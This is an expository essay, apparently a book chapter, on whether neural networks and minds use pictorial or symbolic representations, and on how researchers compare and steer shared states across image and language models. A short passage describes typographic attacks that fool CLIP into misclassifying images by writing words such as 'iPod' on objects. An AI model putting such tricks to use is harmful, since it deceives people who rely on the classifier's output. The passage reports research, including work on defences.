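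*T*\* may look like cheating, because it turns the description back into a picture and rotates that. Anderson replies that the formula proves only that some suitable process exists, and a simpler one may do the same job. His example is an experiment in which people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. A pictorial model stores the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, turns the grid a little at each step until it is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. The symbolic model lists the letter's line segments, their lengths, the angles between them, and the angles that fix the letter's orientation. To rotate the letter, it changes only the orientation angles, a little at each step.

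The same method can account for Shepard and Metzler's result. A program that changes a stored angle by one degree sixty times a second takes two seconds to cover 120 degrees, as does a picture that turns at 60 degrees per second. Anderson thinks it is no more arbitrary to assume small, slow changes in a number than small, slow turns of a picture.

Behavioural data can still rule out many encodings. A description that recorded only "The well is north of the hut" would give the same code to maps with different distances, so it would break the condition on *f* and could not reproduce the scanning times. If the students' times did come from their memory of the map, that memory preserved metric distance. This finding concerns the information in an internal state, which either a picture or a sufficiently detailed description can carry.

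### Evidence from processing costs and from the brain

Anderson allowed that efficiency might narrow the choice of format. Programmers can store a picture as a list of symbols, but many operations then take much longer than on an array, which keeps the picture's rows and columns. If people handled spatial material more efficiently than they ever handled words, a defender of a single symbolic code would have to assume that the mind does not use its faster processing for words. Anderson called that assumption "outrageously inefficient".

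The evidence for such a difference was weak. In an experiment by Cooper and Podgorny, people recognised polygons with 24 points as quickly as polygons with 6. Anderson pointed out that the non-matching shapes used to test the complex polygons had more points out of place, so people could reject them while remembering a smaller share of the shape. He added that even a clear difference would show only that there are two codes, not that one is pictorial and the other verbal.

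Brain data could be more direct. Anderson agreed that observing the brain operate on pictures or propositions would settle the question, but he thought such evidence unlikely. Researchers at the time mostly cited differences between the halves of the brain, with the right better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones. Anderson replied that both halves might use the same symbolic data and differ only in the operations they perform on it. Later brain scans showed that imagery can activate early visual areas, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. This is much closer to seeing a picture in the brain, but supporting the pictorial view also requires evidence that later processing depends on that layout.

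Some of this is easier with a neural network, because researchers can read and change every activation and do not have to rely on behaviour. But response times are less useful than with people. A standard image network passes every input through the same sequence of layers, so it would take about as long to compare two objects rotated 180 degrees apart as two that line up, whatever format it uses. Researchers would have to compare difficulty in other ways, such as by how many layers or how much training a network needs for a task.

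### Equal information, unequal work

In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon distinguished informational from computational equivalence. Two representations are informationally equivalent if we can infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. Computational equivalence therefore depends on which operations are available.

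Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo discuss an example from Elisabeth Camp that illustrates the difference. Female baboons belong to ranked families and are also ranked within them. Camp suggests that baboons keep track of this with something like a tree diagram. Suppose there are two families of three females each. A tree needs two branches with three names on each, in order of rank. A list needs 15 sentences of the form "Ada outranks Bea", one for each pair, and 6 more to say which family each female belongs to. We can work out either one from the other, so they are informationally equivalent.

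Suppose the lower family overtakes the higher one. We can update the tree by swapping the two branches, but in the list we have to reverse 9 sentences, and if we miss one, the list will usually contradict itself. The tree cannot contradict itself in this way because each female has only one place in it.

A program could have the tree's advantage without a drawing, by storing the tree as two short lists inside a longer one and swapping them in a single step. So finding that a system updates its knowledge efficiently shows how changing one part of its representation affects the rest, but not that the system has a picture inside.

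### Format as a set of constraints

Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo (2024) propose that a format is the set of constraints that determine how a system can transform its vehicles. Inner constraints limit the values that one vehicle can take. Outer constraints are limits that the value of one vehicle puts on the values of others. Each sentence in the baboon list can change independently, whereas moving a branch of the tree changes many relations at once.

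They apply the account to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular location. These cells look like an internal map, but neighbouring cells do not stand for neighbouring places. The spatial structure is in how the cells affect each other, since a cell for one location tends to activate the cells for nearby locations. There is also evidence that the same system represents "distances" between abstract concepts. Calling the system a map may lead us to expect a physical layout that it lacks and to overlook its uses outside navigation.

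Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani argue in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* that there is another reason public signs are a poor guide to the format of internal states. People use photographs and sentences to communicate, and these signs depend on conventions and intentions. Later stages of a brain respond to an internal state mechanically and do not interpret it as a reader would.

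If every small difference in constraints made a new format, hardly any two systems would share one. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo therefore accept, as a drawback of the account, that the boundaries between formats depend on what a researcher wants to explain. So the question of whether two networks use the same format has no answer until someone specifies which operations matter.

### Three kinds of state in an image network

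A convolutional network passes small filters over an image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, and the results form a grid called a feature map. A three-by-three-pixel filter shares six of its nine pixels between neighbouring positions, so neighbouring values in the grid tend to vary together. If a cup moves to the right in the image, the pattern it causes in the grid also moves to the right. The next layer combines neighbouring values too, so the network uses the layout. The map's arrangement is pictorial, but its elements need not be, since a single number may indicate a handle at some position without resembling one.

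A set of patch vectors has different constraints. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a transformer 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The step that mixes information between positions applies the same rule to every pair of patches, whether or not they are neighbours. Shuffling the patches would then only shuffle the outputs in the same way, so designers add information about position to each vector. The set can carry the same information about layout as a feature map, but the network has to learn from the data which patches are neighbours. Before training, I would call the set neither pictorial nor symbolic. Training may create constraints that make it more like one or the other.

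A pooled vector is the average of all the patch vectors. If there are 196 patch vectors of 768 numbers each, pooling reduces 150,528 numbers to 768. Averaging removes the spatial layout, so the result is not pictorial, but that does not make it symbolic.

*The Best Game in Town*, by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, attributes six properties to a language of thought, a system of internal symbols that combine somewhat as words do. We can use these properties to judge how language-like a state is. The table adds a possible test for each property in a network.

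| Property | Example in language | What to look for in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | We can delete "square" from "a pink square object" and keep "pink" | Removing the direction for "square" leaves the encoding of the colour intact |
| Role-filler independence | "John" is the same word in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" | The same vector stands for John in both roles |
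| Predicate-argument structure | "John smokes" applies a predicate to a subject | Separate states for John and for smoking combine into a claim |
| Logical operators | "Not" can deny any statement | One operation negates many different states |
| Inferential promiscuity | One premise can serve in many inferences | Many kinds of inference can use the state automatically |
| Abstract content | "Bottle" covers bottles of every shape and colour | The state stays the same across shapes and colours |

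Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat these six properties as matters of degree and do not require a language of thought to have all of them. They do expect the properties to occur together, so they take evidence for some as evidence for the rest. They also insist that the structure be in the vehicle. A network with a single unit for "John smokes" could express that claim, but the unit would have no separate parts for John and for smoking.

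A feature map comes closer than a photograph to having discrete constituents. Cutting a region out of a photograph removes its colour and shape together, but switching off one filter across a feature map might remove a colour and leave the edges. A pooled vector can have fairly abstract content, because one of its directions might respond to cups anywhere in the image. Nothing in the design of the three states guarantees predicates, logical operators or wide use in inference, so researchers would have to test the trained network for these.

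Pooling can lose information about which object plays which role. If each patch vector recorded only what is in its own patch, with no information about position or surroundings, averaging would give the same result for a cup to the left of a bowl as for a bowl to the left of a cup. Vectors in trained networks usually contain more than this, so the two averages can differ, but something in the vectors has to encode which object is where.

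### Can a network combine concepts without an inner language?

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that problems of this kind prevented neural networks from explaining human thought. People can think indefinitely many new thoughts and recombine the concepts in them, as the generality constraint requires. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that thoughts are compositional, which they took to require a language-like format that most networks lacked.

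Paul Smolensky replied with a way to build structure out of vectors, the tensor product. We give each object a vector and each role a vector, multiply every number in the one by every number in the other, and add up the results. Let cup = (1, 0), bowl = (0, 1), left = (1, 0) and right = (0, 1). With one row for each object and one column for each side, the two scenes give different tables:

| | Cup left, bowl right | Bowl left, cup right |
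|---|---|---|
| Cup row | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bowl row | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The network multiplies the table by the vector for "left" to retrieve the object on the left. This picks out the first column, which is (1, 0), or cup, in the first scene and (0, 1), or bowl, in the second. An average of the two object vectors would be (½, ½) in both scenes.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that this only simulates compositionality, because the original elements do not keep their identity in the product. This is hard to see in the example above, because cup's vector is still visible as a column. With less tidy vectors, each number in the table can mix contributions from both objects. A network can still recover cup's vector exactly if the role vectors are at right angles and have length one, but it has to compute that vector because it cannot read it directly from the table.

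The disagreement is about whether a thought's parts must be physically present in it as separate pieces, or whether later processing only needs to be able to recover and use them. The philosopher David Chalmers accused Fodor and Pylyshyn of a "lack of imagination" about which formats could support systematic thought. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani side with him, citing later work which indicates that networks can approximate compositional behaviour through many soft constraints, without explicit symbols or rules.

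I think recoverable parts are enough for sharing a concept in the sense used here, provided that the network uses them. The working definition of a concept does not require a thought's parts to be arranged side by side like words on a page. It would be good evidence of such use if the network itself recovered the cup from either role by the same operation, even in combinations absent from its training data.

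## Comparing networks trained separately on pictures and on text

Suppose one network has learned only from photographs and another only from text. Comparing their state vectors number by number would not show whether they share any concepts. The vectors may have different lengths, and even if the lengths match, training starts from random weights, so the fifth number in one vector need not correspond to the fifth number in the other. Philosophers were debating how to make such comparisons long before networks were large enough to try them on pictures and text.

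### Churchland's proposal and its critics

In 1989, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a network's concepts are positions in its activation space, the space of its possible activation vectors. In his early examples, each axis stands for a property. A colour, for instance, is a point whose coordinates give the response to different ranges of wavelengths. On this view, two thinkers have the same concept if their states occupy the same position.

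Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two states can occupy the same position only if they are in the same space. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) quotes the central passage. Two spaces are the same only if their dimensions stand for the same properties, so we would first have to know when two dimensions have the same meaning, but sameness of meaning is what the proposal was supposed to explain. Fodor and Lepore also objected to making the content of each thought depend on its relations to all the others. What you mean by "dog" would then depend on what you mean by "lightbulb", and people with different ideas about lightbulbs could not quite share a thought about dogs.

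According to Townsend's *Representation in Neural Networks* (2023), Churchland revised his view in 1998. He no longer relied on the axes and instead tied content to a state's position relative to other states. For example, two networks might each sort faces into four families. In each network, we average the states caused by a family's faces to get a typical point for that family, and join the four points with lines to form a solid. The two solids may be in different places and face different ways, but if they have the same shape, we can match the families' points without knowing what any axis stands for. The pattern of distances among a network's states is called its representational geometry. Since two shapes can match more or less closely, Churchland replaced identity of content with similarity of content.

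### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

Churchland's evidence came from Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who published their experiments in 1998 and again in a journal article in 2000. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of light intensities measured at 12 wavelengths. Different groups of networks received the samples in different codes, which Laakso and Cottrell likened to the sensory systems of different species.

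| Code | How it presents a sample | Input numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Each intensity as a number from 0 to 1 | 12 |
| Binary | Each intensity as eight zeros and ones | 96 |
| Gaussian | Each intensity as a bump of activity across five units | 60 |
| Sequential | The sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, one unit per digit | 3 |

To compare two networks, Laakso and Cottrell recorded each sample's activation vector in the hidden layer, which lies between input and output. They measured the distance between every two vectors within a network, which gives 627 × 626 / 2 = 196,251 distances for 627 samples, and correlated one network's distances with the other's. If the distances from red to yellow, yellow to blue and red to blue are 1, 2 and 3 in one network and 10, 20 and 30 in the other, the correlation is 1. The networks can have different numbers of hidden units, and rotating or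 uniformly enlarging one network's activation space doesn't change the correlation.

Networks with the same code but different starting weights correlated above 0.87. Correlations between the real, binary and Gaussian groups were above 0.8. Part of this agreement existed before training, since the real and Gaussian codes had almost the same geometry and the binary code correlated with both at about 0.6. But the networks did not simply copy their inputs. In a second experiment with the real code, distances in the hidden layer correlated with distances in the input at only 0.23 on average, while networks with 3 to 10 hidden units correlated with each other at 0.93.

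The sequential code is the most relevant to pictures and symbols because it works rather like a set of names. Its geometry was almost unrelated to that of the other codes. In the first experiment, the trained networks that used it were somewhat less similar to the others. In the second, they correlated with the real-code networks at only about 0.3, and Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training probably explains the lower figure. The code was not completely arbitrary, because the samples in the original data set were already grouped by colour, so a sample's number gave some clue to its category.

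*Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* uses a cleaner contrast between two ways of encoding lines of eight different lengths. In its "thermometer" code, a line of length 4 is 11110000, while in its "place" code it is 00010000. The thermometer code puts length 4 at a distance of 1 from length 5 and 2 from length 8, so it preserves some of the relations between lengths. In the place code, every length is the same distance, √2, from every other. A network that receives the place code can learn only from training that 4 is more like 5 than like 8. Language models are in a similar position, because a token's number in the vocabulary contains no information about its meaning. They have to learn any useful geometry from how the tokens occur together in text.

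Laakso and Cottrell's networks also learned the same five labels. Any network that succeeds must keep the reds apart from the blues, so the task itself produces some of the similarity. Townsend, who repeated the colour experiments with similar results, found that this effect can be large. In networks trained to identify people from photographs, with 5 to 25 hidden units, the correlation over all photographs averaged 0.83 on one set of faces and 0.74 on another. The correlation between the average points for each person was only 0.07 on both sets. The networks all grouped photographs of the same person together, but there was almost no match in which people they placed near each other. In networks with 80 hidden units, the average points correlated above 0.8. Networks can therefore have a high overall correlation while differing almost completely in how they relate categories to each other,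 and Churchland's theory needs those relations to match.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, developed the comparison of distances into a method for neuroscience, where the units of a computer model rarely correspond one to one with measurements from a brain. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a related comparison with much larger networks trained on different kinds of data. They proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on one shared representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, whether they learn from images, text or sound. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, because the hypothesis treats photographs and sentences as two kinds of shadow cast by the same reality.

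If this is right, a language model trained only on text should arrange descriptions of scenes much as an image network arranges photographs of them. Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to DINOv2, an image network trained without captions, and the captions to a range of language models.

Their measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score, compares only the items closest to each other. For each image, we find the *k* other images whose vectors in the image network are most similar to its own. We do the same for its caption in the language model, and count how many items are in both sets. For item *i*:

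*s*ᵢ = (number of neighbours in both sets) / *k*

The score for the two networks is the average of *s*ᵢ over all items. Suppose that *k* = 2 and a dog's nearest neighbours are wolf and cat in the image network, and cat and leash in the language model. Only cat is in both sets, so the dog scores 1/2. The networks might disagree because a wolf looks like a dog and a leash does not, but people often write about dogs and leashes together. If a cup had bowl and vase as neighbours in one network and coffee and saucer in the other, it would score 0, and the average for the two items would be 1/4.

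Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama. At *k* = 10, the setting Huh and colleagues had used, the score was 0.135. On average, between one and two of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both models. Random neighbours would give about 0.01, so the agreement was not due to chance. Huh and colleagues had expected convergence because stronger language models scored higher in their tests.

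### Agreement in larger collections

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two photographs may be neighbours only because the collection contains nothing closer to either. If only two of the pictures show cars, both networks are likely to place them close together, even if the networks would arrange a thousand cars very differently.

Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the same 1,024 items as queries, but looked for their neighbours in larger collections. With 15 million image-caption pairs, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at *k* = 1. Both networks now had closer neighbours available for each item, but the nearest ones differed between the networks. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbour in the image network might be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same model of car.

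However, the score stayed stable when *k* grew with the collection, at *k* = *n*/100, where *n* is the number of items. A fixed *k* makes the test much stricter as the collection grows. Ten neighbours are roughly the nearest 1 per cent of 1,024 items, but fewer than one in a million of 15 million items, where the nearest 1 per cent would be 150,000. The original score of 0.135 showed that the networks' broad neighbourhoods overlap, and they still overlap in the larger collections.

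Koepke and colleagues showed that the test does not give every pair of networks a low score by comparing networks of the same kind. OpenLlama and a larger version of itself, and DINOv2 and another image network, scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Two sizes of one language model have much in common and would be expected to score higher, but these scores are far above 0.008. The 15 million pairs came from the web collection LAION, so size was not the only change, but the score had already dropped sharply with a million pairs from Wikipedia.

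Captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, so the language models might have lacked the detail to find the same neighbours as the image networks. To test this, Koepke and colleagues gave the language models generated descriptions of up to 500 words for each image in a set of 1,000 classes. They then correlated the rank order of all the distances, as in Laakso and Cottrell's method, so that even distant pairs counted. Agreement between image networks and language models rose with description length up to 100 to 250 words, then levelled off at 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement among image networks. Language models agreed closely with each other about the order of images within a class (0.94 to 0.98), so the fine structure in their states was not noise. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both kinds of network represent fine detail consistently but organise it differently.

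They also compared the average points for the classes. The correlation was 0.79 between image networks and language models, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image networks. The agreement is therefore mostly in coarse structure, and even there it is weaker than between networks of the same kind.

These results are evidence against the idea that all networks converge on one representation, but much weaker evidence against shared concepts. If forming a concept means discarding detail, as Dretske holds, two networks could both have the concept of a car while one sorts cars by pose and the other by model. However, the agreement may be too coarse to show that they share a specific concept. With 1,000 classes of equal size, the nearest 1 per cent of images amounts to ten classes' worth. Two networks could agree at this level because both put cups near other crockery, even if neither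 could tell a cup from a bowl. The comparison of average points is better evidence for concepts like "cup", because it shows how the networks relate individual classes.

### Cleaner captions

Koepke and colleagues also questioned the trend towards convergence. When they measured language ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer language models matched DINOv2 less closely than the earlier trend predicted. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, argue that the captions partly explain this result. The captions from Wikipedia are short and noisy, and often describe little of what is in the picture.

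They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and correlated each model's agreement score with its result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions from DOCCI, a set of images that people had described carefully. When another model cut the DOCCI captions to about a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so length alone did not explain the difference. Ability in mathematics had no significant correlation with agreement. This makes sense if the knowledge that the two kinds of network share is about ordinary things, which has little to do with arithmetic.

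Separately trained image and language models scored above 0.3 with clean captions, and two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. These comparisons all used 1,024 items and *k* = 10, so they measure the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues also found. Together, the two studies suggest that the broad structure of better language models can match that of image networks more closely, but neither gives evidence that the fine structure converges.

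Herbst and colleagues also tested CLIP, which learned from image-caption pairs to give each image and its caption similar vectors. Its image and text halves scored lower than some pairs of networks that were trained separately. This can happen because CLIP learns to match an image directly with a caption, whereas the score compares relations among images with relations among captions. A system can therefore connect a particular picture with the right words and still have a modest score, so we cannot judge from the score alone how well it makes this connection.

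### When separately trained networks must agree

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that, under certain conditions, separately trained networks must learn representations that agree. The theorem covers joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn from pairs of related inputs, such as two photographs of one scene. One part of the training objective pushes the network to give both members of a pair similar vectors, and another part prevents it from giving every input the same vector.

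The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states *z*. Each state has one photograph and one caption, and no two states have the same photograph or the same caption. A pairing rule determines how often any two states go together in training. If the image network and the text network use the same pairing rule, and the best solution to the training problem is unique up to rotation, then for every state

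image vector of *z* = *Q* × (text vector of *z*)

where *Q* is one fixed rotation, which may include a reflection. Rotations and reflections leave distances unchanged, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score would be 1 at every *k*.

The main step of the proof is that replacing photographs with captions only relabels the states, so the two networks solve the same problem and reach the same solution, apart from a rotation or reflection. For example, a room might have north, east, south and west walls, with a pairing rule that pairs each wall equally often with the two walls next to it. If each vector has two numbers, the best solution puts the walls, in order, at the corners of a square. A network trained on photographs of the walls learns this square, and so does one trained on their names, though its square may be turned or flipped. Whether the input is pictorial or symbolic makes no difference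 in this idealised case, because the geometry comes from which states go together in training.

Real training breaks most of these assumptions. A caption rarely determines a photograph, since "a dog on a beach" fits many scenes. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the best possible solution, and Balestriero and LeCun prove that this solution is unique only for one form of the objective and under a further mathematical condition. But they also show that if the pairing rules differ, the disagreement between the networks stays below a bound that grows with the difference between the rules.

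Some training methods should produce less agreement between picture and text networks. We can't recover a photograph's viewpoint from its caption, or the caption's wording from the photograph. A network trained on pairs of crops from the same photograph may use part of its vector to record the viewpoint, because both crops share it. Two photographs of a scene taken from different places share only the scene. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction, the usual training method for language models, is like learning from crops because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation.

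In their experiments, a text network that learned from two descriptions of the same scene agreed with DINOv2 about as well after 21.6 million training samples as a network trained on next-token prediction did after 900 million. After 900 million samples, the first network scored 0.184, while a language model more than 600 times larger scored 0.154. These results support their account of what produces agreement. However, they again tested with 1,024 Wikipedia images and *k* = 10, so the results do not show that the fine structure agrees too.

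### Similar geometry from different properties

The example of the four walls also shows that two networks can have the same geometry but represent different things. If we replace the walls with the seasons and pair each season with the ones before and after it, the best solution is the same square, although one network would have learned about directions and the other about times of year. A square also looks the same after a quarter turn, so we could not use the geometry alone to determine which season to match with north. This problem does not arise in the experiments on images and text, because the researchers already know which caption belongs to which picture.

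Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, raised a similar objection to Churchland's revised theory. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* retells their example. One person represents a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another represents it as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people represent it differently. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how to compare spaces with different dimensions, but Fodor and Lepore called this an "egregious ignoratio elenchi", an answer to the wrong question, because their question was when two states mean the same thing.

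In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed that real networks can differ in this way. They trained one network to classify images of ten kinds of thing, such as dogs and ships. They trained another on images with a single added pixel, whose position indicated the category. They chose the positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between the categories in the first network. If the first network put dogs near cats and far from ships, the dog pixel was near the cat pixel and far from the ship pixel.

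The second network learned to rely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly when it was there and near chance when it was not. But with the pixel present, its geometry matched that of the ordinary network almost as well as two ordinary networks match each other. In a later experiment, networks that relied on a small added patch, and so presumably did not see objects as a monkey does, matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys as well as normally trained networks did.

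Dujmović and colleagues had arranged these coincidences, but they argue that similar ones are likely in ordinary data. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so networks that rely on different properties can still group them the same way. Similarly, an image network might put dogs near cats because of their fur, and a language model might because people write about feeding both. Their coarse geometries would agree, and longer captions would not necessarily reveal that the two networks relied on different properties.

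Changing the test images can reveal that two networks rely on different properties. When Dujmović and colleagues removed the pixels, the match disappeared, and it was also much weaker for networks trained with pixels in unrelated positions. A researcher who suspects such a difference can look for items that have one property without the other, such as a hairless cat or a furry toy ship. This can rule out particular explanations, but only ones the researcher has thought of.

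How far geometry can show that two states are the same depends on what counts as the same. Researchers who pair photographs with captions know that each photograph and its caption have the same referent. If the networks group many such pairs in similar ways, this is some evidence that their states track the same broad categories, especially when the test items separate those categories from other properties that could explain the grouping. But geometry alone cannot establish what the states are about.

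Comparing nearest neighbours is a poor way to measure shared information. In the dot grid, one network might place dots in the same row close together, while another groups them by whether they are on light or dark cells. If both still record the exact cell, they carry the same 6 bits, yet the nearest neighbours can be completely different. Two networks can also share coarse structure even though one records far less detail.

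Similar geometry can also be evidence that two networks share a concept, because part of having the concept of a dog is treating dogs as more like wolves than like ships. According to structural theories of content, these similarity relations help determine what a state represents. But a concept must also play a part in combinations and inferences, and the experiments compare activation vectors without testing how the networks use them. Testing this requires intervening on the networks, for instance by checking whether a steering vector from a language model has the corresponding effect in a vision model.

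## Finding and changing shared states inside networks

Suppose a number inside a network goes up whenever the input is a photograph of a cup or the word "cup". The number could be a shared state that the network uses, or later layers could work out their answers from other numbers. An intervention such as steering can show whether the network uses it.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

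In 2005, neuroscientists described cells in the human brain that respond to one particular person, whether the subject sees a photograph, a drawing or the person's written name. The best-known cell responds to the actress Halle Berry. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports similar units in CLIP, the network that learned to match images with captions. One responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume.

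Goh and colleagues studied CLIP's image encoder, which received the word "spider" as a picture of letters, so both inputs were pictorial in the sense used here. The network had learned to recognize written words, and the unit responds in much the same way to an image of a spider and an image of the word.

These units respond to more than their labels suggest. A "yellow" unit also responds to pictures of the words "banana" and "lemon", and a "morning" unit responds to breakfast. The Donald Trump unit responds weakly to his vice-president, Mike Pence, though more than 90 per cent of the images that activate it very strongly relate to Trump himself. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* therefore warns against reading too much into the term "concept neurons" and compares the units to topics, which group things that people tend to mention together. Most people whom CLIP recognises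 have no unit of their own. OpenAI's post *Multimodal neurons* adds that nobody could find a "San Francisco" unit, although CLIP could often identify photographs taken there.

The shared units also make CLIP easy to fool. OpenAI describes a "finance" unit that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". CLIP classified a picture of a poodle as a piggy bank when it had dollar signs written over it. It also classified an apple bearing a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. Researchers were still working on defences five years later, for example in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026).

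These failures suggest that a word and a picture can compete for one state. They are weaker evidence than a direct intervention would provide, because the experimenters changed the image rather than the unit, and the word may have affected the answer without acting through that unit. CLIP also had to divide its confidence among a list of labels. If no label describes an apple with a note on it, the network could encode both the apple and the note and still choose "iPod".

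The apple example also shows why a shared response may not amount to a shared concept. A note that says "iPod" is not an iPod, and anyone who has the concept and can read knows the difference. If a unit responds equally to the thing and its name, something else in the network has to record which one is in the picture, or the network has merged two things that a thinker needs to keep apart.

### Eyes in drawings made of text

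Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, looked for shared states in Claude, the language model made by their company, Anthropic. They had Claude produce smiley faces in two kinds of text, ASCII art and SVG. ASCII art arranges ordinary characters into a picture, such as two @ signs for eyes. SVG is code that describes shapes, so one line might specify a black circle with a radius of 5 units, 35 units from the left edge and 40 from the top. The researchers deleted any comments that named the face or its parts, then examined the features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a middle layer of Claude Haiku 3.5.

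One feature responded to the eyes in the ASCII face, to the eyes in the SVG face and to prose about eyes in several languages. It responded to an @ sign only after a few characters that suggested the top of a head, and to the SVG eyes only after a circle that could be a face. The feature therefore depends on a shape's role in a larger drawing as well as on the shape itself.

The order of the text also mattered, because Claude's state at one position can draw only on what came before. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face, the response disappeared. In an SVG dog that a person had drawn, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature responded until the researchers swapped them. A nose and a pair of eyes do not normally overlap, so the finished drawing should look the same in either order. The features track what the text has made likely so far,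 which can differ from what a viewer of the finished picture would see.

They can also respond to the wrong thing. When the researchers moved the curves of the dog's mouth away from its eyes, a "mouth and lips" feature responded most strongly to the dog's collar, a red rounded rectangle. Tarng and colleagues compare this to people seeing faces in clouds. If the feature represents mouths, it misrepresents the collar. But it might represent something broader, such as mouth-like shapes near eyes, in which case the response was correct.

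To test whether features affect what the model draws, the researchers gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for an SVG smiley face and asked for a similar one. The original mouth is a curve whose ends are 60 units from the top, with a third point at 80 that pulls the middle down into a smile. Placing that point at 60 would make the mouth straight, and placing it at 40 would make it a frown. Without steering, the model drew another smile. When the researchers subtracted a feature they had labelled "say smile", it drew a frown, and when they subtracted about half as much, it drew a straight mouth. Subtracting this feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Adding a "say cat" feature gave the SVG face ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

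The researchers had found these features by searching for activity on ordinary sentences about smiles or cats. A feature identified from prose therefore controlled the shape of a drawing, which is much better evidence that the network uses a shared state than activity on both prose and drawings would be.

However, the feature that turned the smile into a frown was not the "eyes" feature, and the two were in different models. The researchers identified "eyes" by the inputs that activate it and "say smile" by the words it makes more likely. "Say smile" was also active on the ASCII face just before the mouth, so it activates without experimenters intervening. But Tarng and colleagues found that features that drive output, as "say smile" does, steer better than features that respond to input. It therefore remains unclear how much the model uses a feature like "eyes" when it draws. The researchers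 who studied the ASCII face report chosen examples without success rates, and ask readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

The inputs were also all symbolic. An ASCII face looks like a face to us, but Claude receives it as a sequence of tokens, where a mouth drawn directly below a nose can come many characters after it. SVG code describes a picture without looking like one. The study shows that three symbolic encodings, two of which specify pictures, can activate one feature. Testing whether a photograph and a word can do the same requires a model that takes images as input.

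### Different components for pictures and text

Such a model seems to combine the two kinds of input late. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma-3-4B, which turns each image into 256 vectors and processes them alongside the text. Features that combined visual and semantic content appeared only in the higher layers. Visually similar features stayed grouped together, so the language part of the model kept a distinct visual organisation. Yang and colleagues confirmed by steering that some features affect the output, but they did so in a substitute network that uses simpler parts to approximate some of the original ones.

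A model might also use different components to do the same task on pictures and on text. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, using three models and five tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In the counting task, the model received either a list such as "car flower banana" or an image of those objects, and was asked how many bananas there were. In three others, it had to give the colour of an object in a certain position, a fact about a person or landmark, or the mood of a scene. The fifth task was arithmetic. Its image version showed a sum such as "56 + 14" on a white background, so both versions used symbols and the task tests reading more than picture understanding.

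For each version of each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's preference for the right answer. They estimated how much the model's answer would change if each component behaved as it does for a different prompt, such as one with another number of bananas. They then ranked the components by this estimate and kept the smallest set that preserved more than 80 per cent of the preference when all the other components behaved as they would for the different prompt. For example, if the whole model favours the right answer by 10 points and a model with no working components favours neither answer, a circuit has to favour the right one by more than 8 points.

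On average, the text and image circuits for a task shared only 18 per cent of their components. The researchers grouped each circuit's components by the part of the prompt they process, then swapped groups between the two circuits. For example, they ran the text task with the text circuit's components for the data and the answer, but the image circuit's components for the question.

| Part of the prompt | Average overlap above chance | Effect of a swap |
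|---|---|---|
| Data (the list or the image) | Close to 0% | As bad as using random components |
| Question | 12% | Little loss |
| Answer | 38% | Little loss |

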